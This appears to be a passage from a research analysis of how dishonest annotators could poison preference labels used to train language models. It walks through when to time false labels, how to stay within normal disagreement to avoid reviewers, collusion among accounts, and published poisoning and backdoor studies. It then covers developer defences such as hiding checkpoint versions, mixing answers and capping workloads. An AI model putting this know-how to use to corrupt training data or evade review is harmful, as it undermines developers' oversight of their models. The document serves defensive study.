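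Concentrating false labels just after an update may achieve little if the developer collects a whole round of labels before training on them. In a weekly loop like Anthropic's, labels from Monday and Friday would go into the same training run. If old labels stay in the training data, an attacker could gain more by starting early, which requires no observation.

Waiting for an update makes more sense if the new checkpoint shows the target behaviour more often and so produces more mixed pairs. Waiting could also help if the developer gives recent labels more weight. To exploit a new checkpoint, the attacker has to know when it arrived and whether the behaviour became more common, and small increases take days or weeks to detect. The grid experiment by Yang and colleagues is only loosely related, since its attacker falsified results less often as training went on because the policy had changed,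 not because they were timing their labels.

To stop once the goal is reached, an attacker needs a reliable estimate of the behaviour rate. Suppose the attacker wants the *Harbour Post* recommended in at least 20% of answers about news, and 30 of the latest 100 recommend it. The 95% interval runs from about 21% to 40%, so the attacker can be fairly confident of having succeeded. If they carried on at a rate of 30%, 42 in every 100 pairs would contain exactly one answer recommending the *Harbour Post*, and they would follow the card's instruction to favour that answer each time. Stopping would avoid any false labels they would have given to those 42 pairs.

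Later training could undo the change once an attacker stops labelling dishonestly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used example answers to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. The model learned to imitate these answers before preference training began. Preference training on honest labels then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. An attacker's change might be more likely to last if the developer keeps old labels in the training data, but the attacker would have to keep watching the model to know whether it had.

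An attacker who wants to stay within the normal range of disagreement has to know how often honest annotators disagree and whether their own labels are attracting attention. Suppose honest annotators agree with a reviewer 63% of the time, the rate Anthropic's researchers measured, and the reviewer checks 200 labels. An honest annotator can expect 126 agreements, with a standard deviation of about seven. If an attacker reverses 10% of their labels at random, their expected agreement falls to 60.4%, or about 121. A reviewer could easily attribute a gap of five to chance. After 2,000 checks, however, the expected gap would be 52 and the standard deviation only about 22, so a developer could detect the same behaviour.

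Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, argue that people's preferences differ so much that even a fall of more than 10% in a reward model's accuracy need not make the data look suspicious. RankPoison caused a much smaller fall, lowering its reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 69.9% to 69.0%. These results suggest that false labels can go unnoticed among honest disagreements in a finished dataset. RankPoison involved no feedback from a supervisor, so it doesn't show how well an annotator could use warnings or quality scores to adjust the number of false labels from week to week.

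Attackers working together could pool their observations as well as their labels. Ten people could detect a rise from 2% to 6% in half a day, while one person would need almost five days. They would have to share their counts and know that they were judging the same checkpoint.

Colluding accounts could also outvote honest annotators, but only if they judged the same pairs. Because HelpSteer3 kept only the three closest labels, three colluders among five annotators could have reversed a result. But if the system had randomly assigned five people to each pair, with equal workloads, 100 colluders among 6,400 annotators could have expected to hold three places on only one or two of the 40,476 pairs.

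Wu and colleagues suggest an attacker might create fake accounts or pay existing annotators, but they use this to justify a limit on the number of reversed labels rather than to study how the accounts would cooperate. Crowdsourcing researchers have tested a tool for pooling reports of hidden test questions, but it was not designed to steer a model.

Sanderson and colleagues ran the closest test of combined attacks on a language model, poisoning both the example answers and the later preference labels. In training with a reward model, neither attack had much effect by itself, but together they activated the backdoor. With DPO, the two attacks reinforced each other. On the smallest model, an attack that only reversed preference labels had to reverse 2% of the pairs to succeed every time. When the attack also poisoned 0.5% of the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, reversing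 1% of the pairs or less was almost always enough.

These attacks happened at different stages of training, so they aren't evidence about several annotators coordinating within one round. Half of the combined attack also required controlling the text of example answers, which labellers normally can't do. The experiment does give developers a reason to be careful about relying on separate safety tests, since two attacks that look harmless alone may succeed together.

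### Knowledge that published attacks assume

Much of the research on reversing labels is about how an attacker could do the most damage with the fewest changes. Finding those changes usually requires comparing every pair in the dataset, which an individual annotator cannot do.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes its attacker as an annotator but assumes this person has the complete labelled dataset. In the paper's simplest analysis, a reward model turns each answer into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learns a weight for each. When a dataset has many more answer pairs than features, different sets of labels can produce exactly the same reward model.

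Their method takes an existing attack and looks for a cheaper one with the same result. Suppose that the existing attack reverses the labels on two pairs whose answers differ by the same amount, d, on every feature. If a third pair differs by 2d in the same direction, reversing that label alone has the same effect. In general, the cheaper attack must satisfy

Φζ = Φ(θ_A - θ_O)

Each column of Φ holds the difference in features between the two answers in a pair. θ_O contains the original probability that each label favours the first answer, θ_A contains the probabilities under the existing attack, and ζ is the smaller change the method looks for. The theory treats a label as a probability that the attacker can adjust by any amount, but a real annotator must choose one answer. According to Kusaka and colleagues, the method reduces the required change most when the dataset is large compared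 with the number of features.

The 2026 attacks on offline DPO by Yang and colleagues also start from the features of every pair. In a simplified kind of policy, known as log-linear, reversing the label on pair i always shifts the training gradient by the same amount, v_i. The attacker looks for a set of pairs F that satisfies

Σ v_i = -g†, summed over the pairs in F

where g† is the gradient that honest training would have at the attacker's target policy. If the shifts cancel this gradient exactly, training on the altered data settles at the target. One algorithm, BAL-A, searches for the smallest suitable set, and another, BMP-A, builds a set one pair at a time. A suitable set may not exist, and finding out whether one does is computationally hard in general.

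In this simplified setting, an attacker who has the full dataset gains nothing from watching the model during training, because reversing a label causes the same shift whatever the current policy is. In more realistic policies, including those of modern language models, the effect of reversing a label generally depends on the model's current parameters. Knowing the model's state could then help an attacker choose which labels to reverse, but they would need far more detail than anyone could get by reading its answers.

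Wu and colleagues consider "white-box" attackers, who know the whole dataset or the design of the reward model, and "black-box" attackers, who don't know the design, or who know and can alter only part of the dataset. Some of their attacks calculate how each label would affect the reward model. Others simply reverse labels on the pairs that most resemble the outcome the attacker wants to promote or suppress.

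The following table compares the knowledge behind each attack with what an annotator or user would normally have.

| Attack | Knowledge or control it assumes | Available to a labeller? |
|---|---|---|
| Online attack, Yang and colleagues | Recognising the target behaviour; the baseline's reward; control of every comparison | Only recognition of the target |
| LLM Hypnosis, Hillel and colleagues | Choice of prompts; ratings of the model's answers | Yes, for deployment users and some contractors |
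| Random reversal, Wang and colleagues | Each answer's length; the honest preference | Yes, for pairs assigned to them |
| RankPoison, Wang and colleagues | The full dataset; a reward model trained on honest labels | No, though they could imitate it by eye |
| Promotion and demotion attacks, Wu and colleagues | From part of the dataset to all of it, with or without the reward model's design | Only the part they label |
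| Cost-minimised flipping, Kusaka and colleagues | The full labelled dataset; the features of every answer | No |
| BAL-A and BMP-A, Yang and colleagues | The features of every pair; the gradient of honest training at the target | No |

Wu and colleagues' study includes an attacker who knows only part of the dataset. Among attackers who select labels for maximum effect, this one comes closest to a real annotator. An annotator could try a rough version of the similarity method on their own queue by reversing labels only on the pairs most relevant to their goal, but they would have fewer pairs to choose from and would have to judge similarity by reading.

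Wu and colleagues achieved nearly 100% success in a safety training task, their most successful case, by altering 0.3% of the labels. Anthropic's weekly loop had collected roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons by its end, and 0.3% of those is about 350. A typical contractor in the select group would have supplied around 730 labels over the five weeks. That is enough labels, but almost half of the contractor's pairs would have had to be as useful to the attack as those in the experiment.

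## How much observing the model is worth to an attacker

An attacker who follows the same labelling rule every week may do as much damage as one who studies each new checkpoint. The value of observation is how much better an attacker's best result is when they can watch the learner than when they can't, on the same budget, which is whatever limits the attack, such as the number of false labels. It can be zero but not negative, because an attacker can always ignore what they see.

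### An example with averages

Consider a learner that only averages the numbers people send it. Honest people supply 80% of the numbers, and their mean is m. An attacker supplies the other 20% and chooses their value, z, which must lie between -1 and 1. The learner's estimate settles at

0.8m + 0.2z

Suppose the attacker wants the estimate to be as high as possible. The best choice is z = 1, whatever m is. If m is 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.36. An attacker who could read the estimate at every moment would still send 1, so observing it doesn't help.

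Now suppose the attacker wants to hold the estimate at 0.30, perhaps because a higher figure would attract attention. They believe m is 0.3, but it is 0.2. If they can't see the estimate, they solve 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2z = 0.30, send 0.3 and end up with an estimate of 0.22. If they can see it, they notice it has settled at 0.22, work out that m must be 0.2 and raise z to 0.7. The estimate then reaches 0.30, so observation has removed an error of 0.08.

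Observing the model helps an attacker when the best action depends on something about the learner that the attacker doesn't already know. If the attacker had been right about m, observing would not have helped them hold the estimate at 0.30 either. Observing also doesn't increase how far the attacker can move the estimate. If m were 0, even z = 1 would bring the estimate only to 0.20.

Any error in reading the estimate carries over into the result. An attacker who reads 0.26 instead of 0.22 will send 0.5 and end up at 0.26, which is 0.04 short of the goal. An error of about 0.04 would be typical if the estimate were a behaviour rate and the attacker judged it from 100 independent answers. The observation would still help, but would remove only about half of the original error.

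The same reasoning applies to the *Harbour Post*. An attacker who wants as many recommendations as possible can follow the card without knowing the current rate, but one who wants to keep the rate near 20% has to know it.

### When the attacker sees everything

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting in which observation can be worth a great deal. Their attacker alters the rewards that a reinforcement learning agent receives. The agent moves between states and chooses an action in each one. It keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. Usually it takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. After each step, it updates the table:

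new Q(s, a) = (1 - α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here r is the true reward and δ is the attacker's change to it, which can't exceed a limit Δ in either direction. The number α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much it values future rewards.

In a non-adaptive attack, δ depends only on the state, the action and the next state, while an adaptive attack can also base it on the Q-table. This closely resembles the distinction between pair-dependent and history-dependent attacks, except that the adaptive attacker observes the learner's progress directly instead of inferring it from past answers.

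The main example is a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should walk into the wall. The attack succeeds only when the attacker's chosen action has the highest value in the Q-table for every state the attacker cares about, so the agent has to visit the leftmost state and learn the wrong action there.

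The non-adaptive attacker chooses in advance Q-values that rank the target behaviour highest, then uses them to derive a fixed change to the reward for each state and action. The method works if Δ is large enough, but it can be very slow. Under the altered rewards, the agent learns to move right, so it reaches the left end only through a run of random moves. With ε = 0.1, it moves left 5% of the time. By the recursion that Zhang and colleagues use, an agent starting beside the goal needs 20 steps on average to reach a left end one state away, 420 steps for two states and 8,040 for three. Each additional state multiplies the wait by roughly 20.

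The adaptive attacker leads the agent there instead:

1. They rank the target states by distance from the start, with the farthest first.
2. They read the Q-table and change each reward by just enough to make the agent prefer moves towards the first state on the list.
3. When the agent arrives, they change the rewards until it prefers the target action.
4. They move on to the next state, preserving the actions they have already taught.

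A single fixed rule can't do this, because the attacker has to encourage leftward moves early and discourage them later. However, the comparison is with rules that stay the same throughout training. An attacker who switched rules at a preset time, without looking at the Q-table, might gain part of the same advantage. The gap between the two attacks therefore combines the value of observing the Q-table with the value of changing the rule during training.

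Zhang and colleagues prove that the adaptive attack's expected cost, measured in steps before the Q-table matches the target, is at most

k × |S||A|H/(1 - ε) + |A|/(1 - ε) × (|A|/ε)^k × D

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, H the length of the longest possible episode (one run from start to finish) and k the number of target states. D is the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect, when the agent takes the best route but still makes random moves.

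The bound for the adaptive attack grows only polynomially with the number of states, |S|, if Δ is large enough never to restrict the attacker. H and D must also stay moderate, as they do in simple grid worlds, and the number of target states must grow no faster than the logarithm of |S|. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the bound's second term by 20. The corresponding bound for the non-adaptive attack grows exponentially. Experiments with rows of 3 to 12 states showed the same pattern, but the paper does not prove that every non-adaptive attack must be this slow.

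On a row of five states, the non-adaptive attack took an average of 9,430 steps and the adaptive one 30.4. These figures exaggerate the value of observation, because Δ, the limit on how much the attacker could change each reward, was 0.2 for the first attack and 1 for the second. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack at equal limits, using machine learning to search for stronger versions. At Δ = 1, the best adaptive attack took 13 steps, while non-adaptive attacks still took many. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones, even though the adaptive attacker could see the entire Q-table.

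Even with a high limit, the attacker needed a plan for using the information. In four experiments, an algorithm that had to learn an adaptive attack from scratch never taught the agent all the target actions, although it could see the whole table. The algorithm did much better when it started from the hand-designed strategy above.

An annotator sees and controls much less than the attacker Zhang and colleagues assume. That attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, reads every Q-value, changes every reward by a chosen amount and sees the effect immediately. An annotator can only choose labels for their own tasks and estimate the effect from the model's later answers. Each update to a Q-table also changes only one entry, so the attacker can teach one action without disturbing the others, whereas training a language model on one subject can change its answers on another.

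The adaptive attacker in the row of states gained most by steering the agent to a state it rarely visited. A contractor who writes prompts doesn't need to steer the model to an unusual subject, because they can ask about it directly. A closer equivalent of the leftmost state is an answer that the model almost never gives. An attacker might train the model toward such an answer in stages, first rewarding recommendations of any little-known newspaper and later only those of the *Harbour Post*. But a fixed card could achieve much the same by telling the attacker to prefer an answer that names the *Harbour Post* and, if neither does, one that names another little-known paper.

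### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same budget

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compares adaptive and non-adaptive attackers that do not see inside the learner. The learner makes 500 choices among five options with unknown average rewards. At each step, the attacker has a 40% chance of being able to alter the reward the learner sees. The non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to each option's reward. The adaptive attacker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and can also use the learner's earlier choices and the true rewards they earned. During training, a penalty discouraged both attackers from exceeding the same limit.

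The table shows the learner's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with always choosing the best option. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 10 repetitions.

| Learner | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 ± 4.8 | 104.2 ± 26.7 |
| Transformer without attack training | 61.6 ± 8.0 | 97.9 ± 18.6 |
| Transformer trained against non-adaptive attacks | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 88.1 ± 20.0 |
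| Transformer trained against adaptive attacks | 38.0 ± 6.4 | 37.1 ± 6.6 |

Thompson sampling is a standard method that chooses each option according to how likely it is to be the best. The adaptive attack may have harmed it slightly more than the fixed attack did, but the difference is well within the uncertainty. Thompson sampling's regret without any attack was only 9.1, so the fixed attack alone caused most of the increase.

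The adaptive attack had a much larger advantage against the transformer trained only on fixed attacks, nearly quadrupling its regret. Training against adaptive attacks removed that advantage. The value of observation therefore depends on the learner as well as on what the attacker can see. A learner that has adjusted to one fixed pattern of false rewards may be vulnerable to an attacker who can change that pattern.

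The adaptive results varied widely between repetitions. The attackers were also neural networks that had to learn their strategies and may not have found the best one, so the comparison may underestimate what an ideal adaptive attacker could do.

### Observing before the attack

An attacker may need observation only to choose a rule, which they can then follow unchanged. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a two-phase attack by someone who initially knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithms. This attacker faces a series of agents learning the same task, and sees each agent's states and actions and the true rewards.

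In the first stage, the attacker replaces every reward with the result of a coin toss. Every action now has the same expected reward, so an efficient learner has to keep trying all of them, and the attacker records what happens. In the second stage, the attacker uses these records to choose a fixed penalty for each action outside the target policy. They leave the rewards for target actions alone, so they alter nothing when the agent behaves as they want.

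The penalty has to exceed the unwanted action's advantage by a safety margin. Suppose the action is worth 0.6 more than following the target policy. An attacker who knows this can subtract 0.6 plus the margin. An attacker who knows only that the advantage is between 0.4 and 0.9 has to subtract 0.9 plus the margin to be sure the penalty works. In this case, not knowing the exact advantage forces the attacker to use a larger penalty but doesn't prevent the attack.

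Rakhsha and colleagues compare this attacker with one who knows the environment from the start. They prove that the less informed attacker's average cost can come close to the other's if the exploration is spread over enough learners. The result is purely theoretical and assumes the attacker controls every reward. An annotator who labelled at random for weeks would also risk losing the job.

An attacker who has already watched agents learn normally can skip the coin tosses. The accuracy of the plan then depends on how often they saw the least common combination of state and action. The nearest equivalent in a labelling project would be a contractor who works honestly for a month, notes which prompts produce one answer with the target behaviour and one without, and then writes a card. The notes would help the contractor choose the prompts, but the contractor would not have to detect any later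 checkpoint or measure its response.

### Attacking without a history

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, test a simpler attack that requires no exploration. The attacker doesn't know the environment or the learning algorithm and keeps no record of earlier steps. They subtract

Δ × d(action, target action)

from each reward, where d is 0 if the agent takes the target action and rises to 1 as its action becomes more different. When there is a fixed set of separate actions, d is simply 1 for any other action. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but under the definitions used here it is non-adaptive, because the penalty depends only on the current state and action.

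The experiments tested the attack on MountainCar, in which a car must climb a hill, and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot must run. The learners used deep neural networks and trained for 240,000 steps on MountainCar and 600,000 on HalfCheetah. When Δ was large enough, the agents' actions stayed close to the target for most of training. When Δ was very small, the agents sometimes behaved almost as if there had been no attack.

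The attack keeps the total change to rewards small by leaving target actions alone. If an agent in MountainCar departs from the target in 5% of its 240,000 steps and the penalty is 3, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 36,000. An attacker who also added 3 to the reward for every target action would change them by a total of 720,000. In tests with a cap on the total, the attacker who also rewarded target actions reached the cap early, and the agent then had time to correct what it had learned. The penalty-only attack could still succeed when the cap was slightly too low, because the agent had learned most of the target actions before the changes stopped.

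These experiments show that a fixed rule can steer a complex learner without any information about its internal state. They don't measure the value of observation, because they didn't include an adaptive attack with the same goal and budget. Observation could have helped with one decision, how large to make the penalty Δ. An attacker who saw no change in the agent's behaviour could raise Δ and try again. A labeller can't make a single false label larger, but can submit more of them.

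### Estimating the learner and choosing when to attack

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, consider an attacker who can interfere in only a limited number of training rounds. In each round, the learner collects experience with its current policy and uses it to produce the next one. The attacker sees this experience before the update and decides whether to alter it:

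1. The attacker works out the most damaging change within the permitted size.
2. They predict the learner's next policy with and without that change.
3. They measure how much the two predictions differ.
4. They attack if the difference is large compared with those in earlier rounds.

The threshold depends on the remaining budget. With 30 attacks left and 100 rounds to go, the attacker interferes if the current round ranks in the top 30% of rounds so far.

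A white-box attacker makes the predictions with a copy of the learner's actual policy. A black-box attacker has to maintain an imitation of that policy, updating it with the same data the learner receives, and still needs to know which training algorithm the learner uses. Neither attacker needs to know the environment in advance.

Sun and colleagues tested white-box attacks on four learning algorithms in five simulated environments. They compared their method with a version that altered the data in the same way but chose the rounds at random. Their method reduced the learner's reward more than the random-timing version in almost all cases. This is direct evidence that knowing the learner's state can help an attacker decide when to act, although an attacker who cannot see the learner may have a better strategy than random timing. An attack that changed rewards at random times and in random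 directions often failed and sometimes helped the learner.

The black-box attack also worked, but less well than the white-box version, so an imperfect copy of the model can be useful, at least to an attacker who sees all the data. An annotator's copy would miss the effect of nearly everyone else's labels, and the annotator couldn't alter a complete batch of training data when the model is most vulnerable.

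### Applying the results to language models

None of these studies trained a language model on people's preferences, so they don't measure how much an annotator would gain from observing one. They do show that an attack can succeed without observing the learner, and that observing it can give anything from no advantage to a very large one. Experiments on language models support the first point, since attacks with fixed labelling rules have changed the models' outputs.

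Annotators would plausibly benefit most from observing the model when they want to keep a behaviour within a range, because they would need to correct for other people's labels, as the attacker in the averaging example corrects for the honest mean. This is untested. But adaptive attacks lost their advantage when Zhang and colleagues allowed only small changes to each reward. If controlling only a small share of the labels has a similar effect, most individual annotators would gain little from watching the model. That is a conjecture, because limiting the size of every change is different from limiting how many labels one person controls.

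An experiment could measure the value of observation by giving three groups of simulated annotators the same number of labels over several rounds. The first group would follow one fixed card, the second would switch cards on a preset schedule, and the third would choose a card after seeing answers from each new checkpoint. Any advantage of the third group over the better of the other two would estimate the value of observation. Researchers would have to run the experiment once with the goal of making a behaviour as common as possible and again with the goal of holding it at a chosen rate, since the averaging example suggests that the two goals could give very different results.

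## Withholding information about the model

Observing the model helps an attacker most when the best label depends on how the model currently behaves. A developer can make the model harder to observe by keeping participants from learning which policy they are judging, when it changes or how it responds to their labels. Labelling projects already take several such measures, usually to improve their data or protect trade secrets. None of the experiments described so far tested these measures against annotators who adapt their labels from round to round, so the case for them as defences rests mostly on reasoning and arithmetic.

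### Removing model names

Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3 both hid models' names and filtered out answers that might reveal them. When models from several companies appear on the same screen, hiding their names makes it harder for an attacker to count only the answers from the model they care about.

In a loop that trains a single policy, a version number reveals more than a company name. An annotator who sees "v7" change to "v8" knows immediately that the model has changed, which they might otherwise need hundreds of answers to detect. The developer loses almost nothing by removing the number, but other clues remain. Classifiers can tell companies' models apart by their word choice, and a sudden change in the length or tone of the answers can reveal a new checkpoint.

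### Assigning prompts

When the developer picks the prompts, an attacker can't put the same question to each new checkpoint and has to wait for relevant prompts to appear in the queue. Assigning prompts also gives the attacker fewer pairs on which to use a fixed labelling card, so it is one of the few measures that weaken a pair-dependent attack.

Cheems and HelpSteer3 both assigned prompts. Random assignment would stop specialists from receiving a steady supply of answers on one subject, as they did in Cheems, but it would also produce worse judgements. According to the Guardian article that Casilli reprinted, Google told contractors working on Gemini in December 2024 to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater said he had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, although he had "no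 knowledge" of either question.

### Mixing answers from several checkpoints

A developer can collect labels on answers from several checkpoints at once. Suppose that the old checkpoint recommends the *Harbour Post* in 2% of its answers about news and the new one does so in 6%. If a quarter of the answers come from the new checkpoint and the rest from the old one, the rate that annotators see is

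0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 2% = 3%

An attacker now has to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. By the same standard, this takes about 3,820 answers each from before and after the update, instead of about 373 each. The table extends the example to other mixtures, assuming that each person reads 80 relevant answers a day.

| Share of answers from the new checkpoint | Rate on screen after the update | Answers needed per period | Working days per period, one person | Working days per period, ten people |
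|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 373 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Half | 4% | 1,137 | 14 | 1.4 |
| A quarter | 3% | 3,819 | 48 | 4.8 |
| A tenth | 2.4% | 21,082 | 264 | 26 |

Mixing delays detection but does not prevent it. When a quarter of the answers came from the new checkpoint, one person could not finish the test within a weekly round. Ten people who pooled their counts would need about five days, roughly as long as one person needed without mixing.

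An attacker who could tell which checkpoint wrote each answer would also recover much of the lost speed. They could ignore the old checkpoint's answers, and would need to read about 1,490 answers in total to find 373 from the new one. However, telling checkpoints apart normally requires sample answers or token probabilities, which annotators judging unreleased checkpoints don't have.

The delay also depends on how the mixture changes. Suppose the developer always mixes the four latest checkpoints in equal parts, and every checkpoint after the update has a rate of 6%. The rate on the screen then rises to 3% in the first week, 4% in the second, 5% in the third and 6% in the fourth. An attacker who compares the fourth week with the week before the update again needs only 373 answers from each. The developer could keep the change hidden for longer only by continuing to draw three quarters of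 the answers from the old checkpoint, which would mean spending most of the labelling budget on a model no longer in training.

Anthropic and Meta both mixed answers in practice, but the effect on an attacker's ability to detect updates remains a calculation.

### Delaying or randomising when labels take effect

A developer could hold each batch of labels for a random number of rounds before training on it. The attacker could still count recommendations of the *Harbour Post*, but would find it harder to link a change to the labels that caused it. If the delay varies between one and four rounds, the effect of one week's labels may also arrive in several small steps that are hard to detect individually.

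Delay would most hinder an attacker who wants to hold a behaviour at a chosen rate. Suppose each round of false labels raises the rate by five percentage points, but only after an extra delay of three rounds. When the attacker sees the rate reach the goal of 20% and stops, three rounds of false labels have yet to take effect, and they will push the rate to 35%. An attacker who knew the delay could stop at 5%, and the pending labels would raise the rate to 20%. A random delay makes this planning less precise. The overshoot may make the attack easier to notice, but it also leaves the model further from honest behaviour.

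An attacker who wants as many recommendations as possible can ignore the delay and keep labelling. So can one who pursues a single target for months and doesn't care which week's labels worked.

Some of Meta's labels for Llama 2 probably didn't take effect until several batches later, but random delay has only been proposed as a deliberate defence.

### Limiting how much one person sees

A cap on each person's tasks limits both what they can observe and how many false labels they can submit, so it weakens history-dependent and pair-dependent attacks. If each account may judge 25 relevant pairs per round, its annotator sees 50 answers. Even if none of them recommends the *Harbour Post*, the true rate could be almost 6%, so the annotator can't tell the old checkpoint from the new one. Collecting 373 answers in a round would take eight accounts, and collecting 3,819 would take 77, so a cap works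 better with mixing.

The cap applies to accounts, and one person may control several. It also means the developer has to recruit more people, any of whom could be dishonest.

HelpSteer3 is a documented example of work spread over thousands of annotators, although the workforce was that large because the project sought specialists and speakers of many languages. Wang and colleagues still report close agreement between annotators, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure is high partly because they had already filtered out outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements, so it is weak evidence that a developer can divide work this finely without losing quality.

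### Hiding test results and outcomes

A developer can check labels after the work is finished, as HelpSteer3 did, or never reveal which tasks were tests. Either measure makes it harder for an attacker to blend in with honest annotators. The developer can also keep evaluation scores, update dates and A/B test results private, although Cursor publishes some of its own.

The closest measure researchers have tested is adding noise to Chatbot Arena's published scores, which helped catch vote-riggers but made the scores somewhat less accurate.

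Workers can still draw conclusions from how a company treats them. A person with several accounts could submit false labels at a different rate from each and see which accounts lose access to the project. Withholding feedback hurts honest workers more, because they can't correct mistakes they aren't told about or appeal a bad score they never see.

A developer may also reveal something through the choice of tasks. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a system that asks for labels where the reward model is most uncertain:

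1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair will win.
3. The system requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

If half of the networks give an answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero and the system selects another pair. The researchers simulated the labels, but a human annotator in such a loop could learn about the networks from the pairs in the queue. If pairs that differ mainly in whether they recommend the *Harbour Post* stop appearing, the networks' predictions about those pairs may have converged. Simple counts would be misleading, though, because the selected pairs are not a random sample of the policy's outputs.

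### Separating workers

Workers who pool their observations can partly undo the other measures, so a developer may try to stop them from doing so. HelpSteer3's annotators judged each pair independently. Companies in AI training and content moderation also use non-disclosure agreements. Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs became the AI industry's tool for surveillance and silence* describes agreements that forbid workers to discuss their jobs even with therapists or relatives, under threat of dismissal or legal action.

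These contracts probably deter honest workers more than someone who has already decided to falsify labels. Some companies also bring workers together, as Anthropic and Scale AI did. The Pulitzer Center reports that Mindrift, a platform that pays people for AI training tasks, celebrated reaching 10,000 workers on its Discord server. If developers kept workers completely apart, they would lose the bug reports that such channels can bring in, and workers could still meet on forums the company doesn't control.

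### What older answers cost

Mixing and delay both make the training data less on-policy, because the current checkpoint learns from judgements of answers it did not generate. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this harms training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often the copy that generated the answers received the latest weights. The labels came from a reward model rather than from people.

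On AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers, the trained model won 53.2% of comparisons when the writing copy never received new weights, 81.6% when the copy received them every ten updates, and 83.1% when it received them after every update. The difference between the last two figures is within the margin of error. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 53.7% when the copy never received new weights, 58.9% when it received them every 100 updates, and 58.7% when it received them after every update.

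A short delay therefore barely reduced performance, while never refreshing the answers reduced it a great deal. But in the first experiment, ten updates covered only about 300 prompts, and Lanchantin and colleagues found a gap of 100 updates too unstable for that task. Anthropic's loop collected about 4,400 comparisons between weekly refreshes, so several more weeks of delay would be well outside the range they tested.

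Asghari and colleagues used more realistic round sizes. They compared training only on the original model's answers, refreshing the policy every 25,600 labels, and updating it after every 64 labels. Refreshing the policy improved results, and they report that shorter intervals helped more. Their best system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of training on the original model's answers with 200,000. Frequent updates account for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the system also chose informative pairs.

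More efficient training may make each dishonest label more influential. A typical contractor in Anthropic's select group supplied around 730 labels, which would be 3.7% of a dataset of 20,000 but less than 0.4% of one of 200,000. A developer who gives up some efficiency to hide updates needs more labels, so each person controls a smaller share of them.

Reinforcement learning on automatically marked problems provides further evidence about old data. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using answers from a version of the model that was always 8, 16 or 32 updates old. Training on fresh answers remained stable, but performance collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, step 150 with 16, and step 130 with 32. In the collapsed runs, successive updates had begun to push the model along nearly the same line. A correction that weakens or skips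 such updates kept training stable.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found less damage in a one-billion-parameter model. The experiment used each batch of answers for 32 consecutive updates, so the data was 32 updates old by the end. When the training method limited how strongly outdated answers could affect an update, accuracy matched that of training on fresh data. Without this limit, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. The limit alone can't explain the difference from Xu and colleagues' results, because their method included one too. A likelier explanation is that the lag returned to zero with every new batch, whereas in their experiment it never fell.

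*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that learning was slower at first when training admitted older answers. The paper separates the time an answer takes to generate from the time it waits to be used. A deliberate delay would add to the waiting time. Jackson and colleagues also expect off-policy training to increase the risk of over-optimising Composer's behaviour.

Mixing in answers from other models can also make training less effective. In *CroCo* (2026), a model trained with DPO on another model's answers improved by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while training on its own answers worked much better. But Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the result depends on the model and on how much preference training it has already had. The table shows their results as percentage-point changes in AlpacaEval win rate.

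| Model and stage of training | Trained on a fixed dataset | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, first round | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr, first round | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr, second round, after a first on the fixed dataset | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, first round | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first benefits from varied answers and later from high-quality ones, which would explain why Zephyr's results reversed. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also reports better results from mixing a model's own answers with others in equal shares. In these studies the other answers came from an outside dataset, which is probably more varied than answers from the model's own earlier checkpoints. Mixing in answers from old checkpoints to hide updates may therefore help less, and it is likely to do the most harm late in training, when on-policy answers seem to matter most.

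### Information about the task

Annotators can do better work when they know more about the task, and this doesn't require any information about the policy. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how such information affects reward models. They started with a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks, and added data that annotators had checked under three conditions:

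| What annotators received | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
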